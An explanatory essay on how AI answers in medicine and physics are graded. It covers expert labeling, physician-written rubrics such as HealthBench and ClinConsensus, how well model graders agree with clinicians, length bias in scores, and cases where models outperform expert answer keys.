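As early as 2022, Google gave clinicians and lay raters different questions when it tested Med-PaLM, a language model adapted for medicine. Clinicians judged, among other things, whether each answer matched the scientific consensus, could cause harm or left out something important. Lay raters judged whether each answer was helpful and addressed what the person had asked.

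The clinicians found 92.6% of Med-PaLM's answers in line with the consensus, practically the same as the 92.9% for answers written by other clinicians. But the lay raters found only 80.3% of Med-PaLM's answers helpful, compared with 91.1% of the clinicians' answers. Google reported both results and left readers to weigh them. That is reasonable in a test, but training would have required deciding how to weigh them. The lay raters also weren't patients asking about their own illnesses, so they were better able to judge whether an answer was clear than whether its advice would work.

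These labels applied only to the answers the raters had read. A new version of the model would write different answers, and both groups would have to label those from scratch.

### From labeling outputs to writing rubrics

A rubric avoids much of that repetition. If a physician earns $180 an hour and takes ten minutes to label each answer, labeling six answers costs $180, the same as an hour spent writing a rubric for the question. A model can then apply the rubric to any number of answers at very little cost.

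Developers could instead ask a model to label the answers directly, but in 2024 this didn't work well for specialized material. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?*, gave leading models the same written guidelines that experts had used to label texts in finance, biomedicine and law. The best model, GPT-4o, matched the experts' labels 67.8% of the time on average. It scored 82.2% on identifying types of contract clauses but only 44.4% on identifying the function of a passage in a legal decision, a skill close to the one item B requires. Having three models discuss their disagreements did not beat the best single model. Those models are long out of date, but the results help explain why developers turned to narrower yes-or-no questions.

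For HealthBench (2025), the best-known example, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians to build 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric. A criterion might reward an answer for telling the user to seek emergency care, or penalize it for recommending an unsafe dose. The physicians gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. A model, originally GPT-4.1, judges which criteria the answer meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the maximum possible.

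Physicians set the weights in HealthBench. They are well placed to judge that stopping background insulin is worse than forgetting to mention water, but they have no special claim to decide how much a clear explanation should count against a complete one. The points are also summed, so an answer that earns 50 of 60 possible points and loses 10 for dangerous advice still scores 67%, which may be more than a safe but brief answer would score.

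Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, took a different approach with 2,500 Chinese medical cases. Physicians wrote or reviewed 30 equally weighted yes-or-no criteria for each case. An answer that meets fewer than ten criteria gets no credit, and each one from the tenth onward adds 1/21 of the full score. This threshold prevents answers from earning credit for a few scattered points, but it doesn't account for how serious an error is. If item C had such a rubric, an answer that met every criterion except the one about background insulin would score 95%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave weighting and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

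The choice of criteria also affects models' scores. On average, the 11 models that Zheng and colleagues tested met 60.2% of the general criteria that recur across cases, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of the criteria about the medical content of a particular case. A larger share of general criteria would have raised every model's score.

### Checking the graders

A model that applies a rubric can misread an answer or a criterion, so developers compare its decisions with those of physicians. For HealthBench, they use the 29,511 physician-graded cases described earlier, which cover 34 widely applicable criteria. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 matched the physicians' labels about as well as physicians matched each other's.

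Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) repeated the check with an openly available grader, Gemma-4-31B, in *MeditronFO*, a project to build medical models with fully public data and code. Zheng and colleagues ran a similar check in which two groups of physicians and several graders each made 82,500 decisions. Both teams used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so that a grader gains little by always giving the more common answer.

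| Test | Physicians against each other | Model graders against physicians |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench cases (Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues) | 0.672 | Gemma-4-31B: 0.698 |
| ClinConsensus cases (Zheng and colleagues) | 0.772 | GPT-5.1: 0.759; Qwen3-8B: 0.777; Qwen3-8B trained on physicians' decisions: 0.826 |

These figures show that some graders predict a physician's label slightly better than another physician does. A grader can do this without knowing more medicine than the physicians. Suppose each physician independently gives the profession's usual answer 80% of the time. Two physicians will agree on 68% of yes-or-no decisions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A grader that always gives the usual answer will agree with each of them 80% of the time, even where the usual answer is wrong.

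The trained version of Qwen3-8B had another advantage because it had learned from physicians' decisions about other models' answers. All three graders in the ClinConsensus test also matched the group of mostly residents better than the group of more senior doctors.

Good agreement on individual decisions doesn't make total scores comparable either. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had two models grade the same HealthBench answers, and the score was 59.9% with one and 69.3% with the other. In ClinConsensus, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two physician groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%. A developer who changes graders halfway through a project could mistake the resulting change in score for progress.

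Rubrics also tend to reward length, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. One model in the MeditronFO project gained 10.0 percentage points on HealthBench after medical training, but its answers also became more than 50% longer. After adjusting for length, the gain was 4.6 points.

Safety is the hardest quality to grade. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues took pairs of answers where clinicians had all preferred the same one, and asked which answer was better on particular qualities. The grader agreed with the clinicians moderately well about clinical soundness and clarity (kappas of about 0.6), but less about safety (kappa of 0.31). The clinicians agreed with one another about safety no better than the grader agreed with them. More training on their labels won't fix this, because the clinicians haven't settled on a standard for the grader to match.

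### Criteria that non-experts can apply

People without specialist training can apply a rubric too. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, using replies to people with psychosis, a condition in which someone loses touch with reality. The team consulted three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists and wrote seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a reply validates a delusion or fails to suggest professional help. Two raters with no clinical training then applied the criteria to 64 replies from four models.

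The two raters reached a kappa of 0.80 over 448 decisions. After the raters settled their differences, the researchers compared three AI graders with the agreed labels. The best grader reached 0.75, and a majority vote of the three reached 0.74. Agreement depended heavily on the question. The best grader matched the raters perfectly on whether a reply suggested professional help, which anyone can see in the text, but the majority vote reached only 0.34 on whether a reply embellished a delusion.

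The clinicians used much of their knowledge to decide what counts as a fault. Under one criterion, it is a fault to challenge a delusion, for example by telling a frightened user that nobody is following them, because this may prompt the person to look for more evidence. Many people would think such a reply helpful. A rater who disagrees with the criterion, or has never thought about it, can still record whether the reply challenged the delusion.

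These raters, however, can't tell when a criterion is wrong for the case. Reese and colleagues also cite guidelines that recommend encouraging patients to re-evaluate their beliefs and offering them other explanations. A gentle question that follows this advice might fail the criterion about challenging delusions. A psychiatrist would notice the conflict, but an untrained rater would just mark the fault. The kappa of 0.80 shows that two people read the criteria the same way, but the researchers say that clinically trained raters might make the ratings more valid.

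The study also gave the raters only messages based on published descriptions of patients with psychosis. In ordinary use, somebody first has to judge whether a message about being watched reflects a delusion or a real stalker. If the person does have a stalker, this rubric would reward the wrong reply.

### When the model knows more than the annotator

Expert labeling assumes that an expert who disagrees with a model is usually right, which is no longer true in some fields. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading expert in the area up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and computing tools, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3.

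The model's score looked lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they took these answers back to the experts, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the experts corrected the errors, the model's answer was right in every case. If the developers had used the original solutions for training, they would have penalized the model for correct answers.

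This becomes common as models improve. Suppose an expert's answer key is right 90% of the time, and the model's errors are independent of the expert's. If the model is right 70% of the time, it is wrong in about 79% of their disagreements. If the model is right 98% of the time, the expert's key is wrong in about 84% of them, even though the key is as accurate as before.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found this pattern across six physics tests. They had physicists review answers that had been marked wrong, each on problems from their own subfield. Of 308 errors, 194 came from the test itself, such as a wrong solution or a missing assumption, 95 came from the grading, and only 19 came from the model. In one case, an automated grader gave no credit for the tension in a rope because the model wrote P/(3√6) and the answer key had √6P/18, which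 is equal.

Both projects probably overstate how well the models did, because the experts mainly rechecked answers that had been marked wrong. If a model and the key shared a mistake, the experts had no reason to check that answer. The errors they did find still stand, but a fair audit should also include a random sample of answers that the key marked right.

#### How far this extends to medicine

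Answers to physics problems with a definite solution are easier to check, because an expert who doubts one can work through the problem again. But a clinician who disagrees with a model's advice about insulin during a fast may have no calculation to redo and no trial that settles the question.

Models also seem to do better than individual doctors on some medical rubrics. Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of the study's cases, and other physicians found that these answers met 34% of the criteria. Models met between 40% and 52%. The samples and graders differed, and a busy doctor may leave out points that seem too obvious to write down. The result still makes sense, because a team that has time to consult guidelines and a colleague to check its criteria can produce a better standard than most of its members would reach in a single answer.

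When a model disagrees with clinicians, its judgment isn't necessarily better than theirs. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most advanced grader they tried, matched the clinicians' unanimous preferences less often than any of the smaller open models. It may have detected problems the clinicians missed, or it may just have applied different criteria. To find out, someone would have to examine the disagreements without knowing which judgment was the model's. Showing clinicians the model's reasoning would help them find their own mistakes, but a fluent argument could also lead them to change a correct label.

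#### Which expert roles remain

The case for hiring experts weakens most when their job is to supply the right answer to a well-defined question, especially if they work alone and nobody checks the result. Paying a physicist to write an answer key, or a doctor to label thousands of routine answers, makes less sense when a model is more accurate and costs far less.

Somebody still has to make sure the question has an answer. In one problem that Ansari and colleagues repaired, the text didn't say which of two standard conventions to use, and the two gave energies that differed by a factor of four. Only a person who knew both conventions would have noticed the omission. The expertise also has to be quite specific. Ansari and colleagues left 14 of the 70 problems in one test unchecked, partly because they lacked people in the right subfields.

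Experts also catch errors that automated checks let through. In the MeditronFO project, one clinician read 60 AI-generated training examples and rejected ten. Two models screening for mistakes found only three of six factual errors and one of four invented details. Earlier, a panel of four clinicians had rewritten the instructions for generating the examples. An instruction to avoid outdated treatments could backfire in places with few resources, presumably because an older drug may be the only one a clinic has, so the panel narrowed it.

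Experts also still have to decide which questions are worth asking. Chandra and colleagues say, from experience rather than measurement, that current models tend to dwell on details physicists find uninteresting and are poor at switching to a more promising problem. In medicine, the equivalent is knowing which omissions from a discharge summary matter enough to include in the rubric.

Knowing more doesn't give a model the authority to decide how far an assistant should defer to a person who wants to fast, for the same reason it doesn't give doctors that authority.

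### Can a rubric carry lived experience?

Physicians wrote the rubrics in HealthBench and ClinConsensus, and researchers working with clinicians wrote the psychosis criteria. Patients could also write criteria, and others could easily apply some of them. For example, any careful reader or model can check whether "the answer gives an exact blood sugar reading at which to stop the fast", though it may take someone who has put off ending a fast to see why that matters.

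A reaction is harder to write down as a criterion. Patients who have often heard "your religion excuses you" as a refusal to help might propose "The answer does not dismiss the user's wish to fast." A grader without their experience then has to judge which wordings sound dismissive, much as the graders in the psychosis study had to judge what embellished a delusion. The patients could help by supplying ten sentences that sound dismissive and ten that don't, but the grader would still be predicting their reaction, and its predictions need checking against the reactions of people with that experience.

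Like written instructions, a rubric misses problems that nobody had met when it was written. If a new glucose sensor sounds an alarm during evening prayers and people start turning it off, an answer that recommends the sensor will still pass last year's rubric.

A developer could measure how much a rubric misses. One group of people who have fasted with diabetes would write criteria after reading one set of answers. A second group would then read new answers without seeing the rubric and describe what was wrong in their own words. If 30 of their 100 objections matched no criterion, the rubric would cover about 70% of what they noticed. The developer could add the missing criteria and repeat the exercise with new people each Ramadan.
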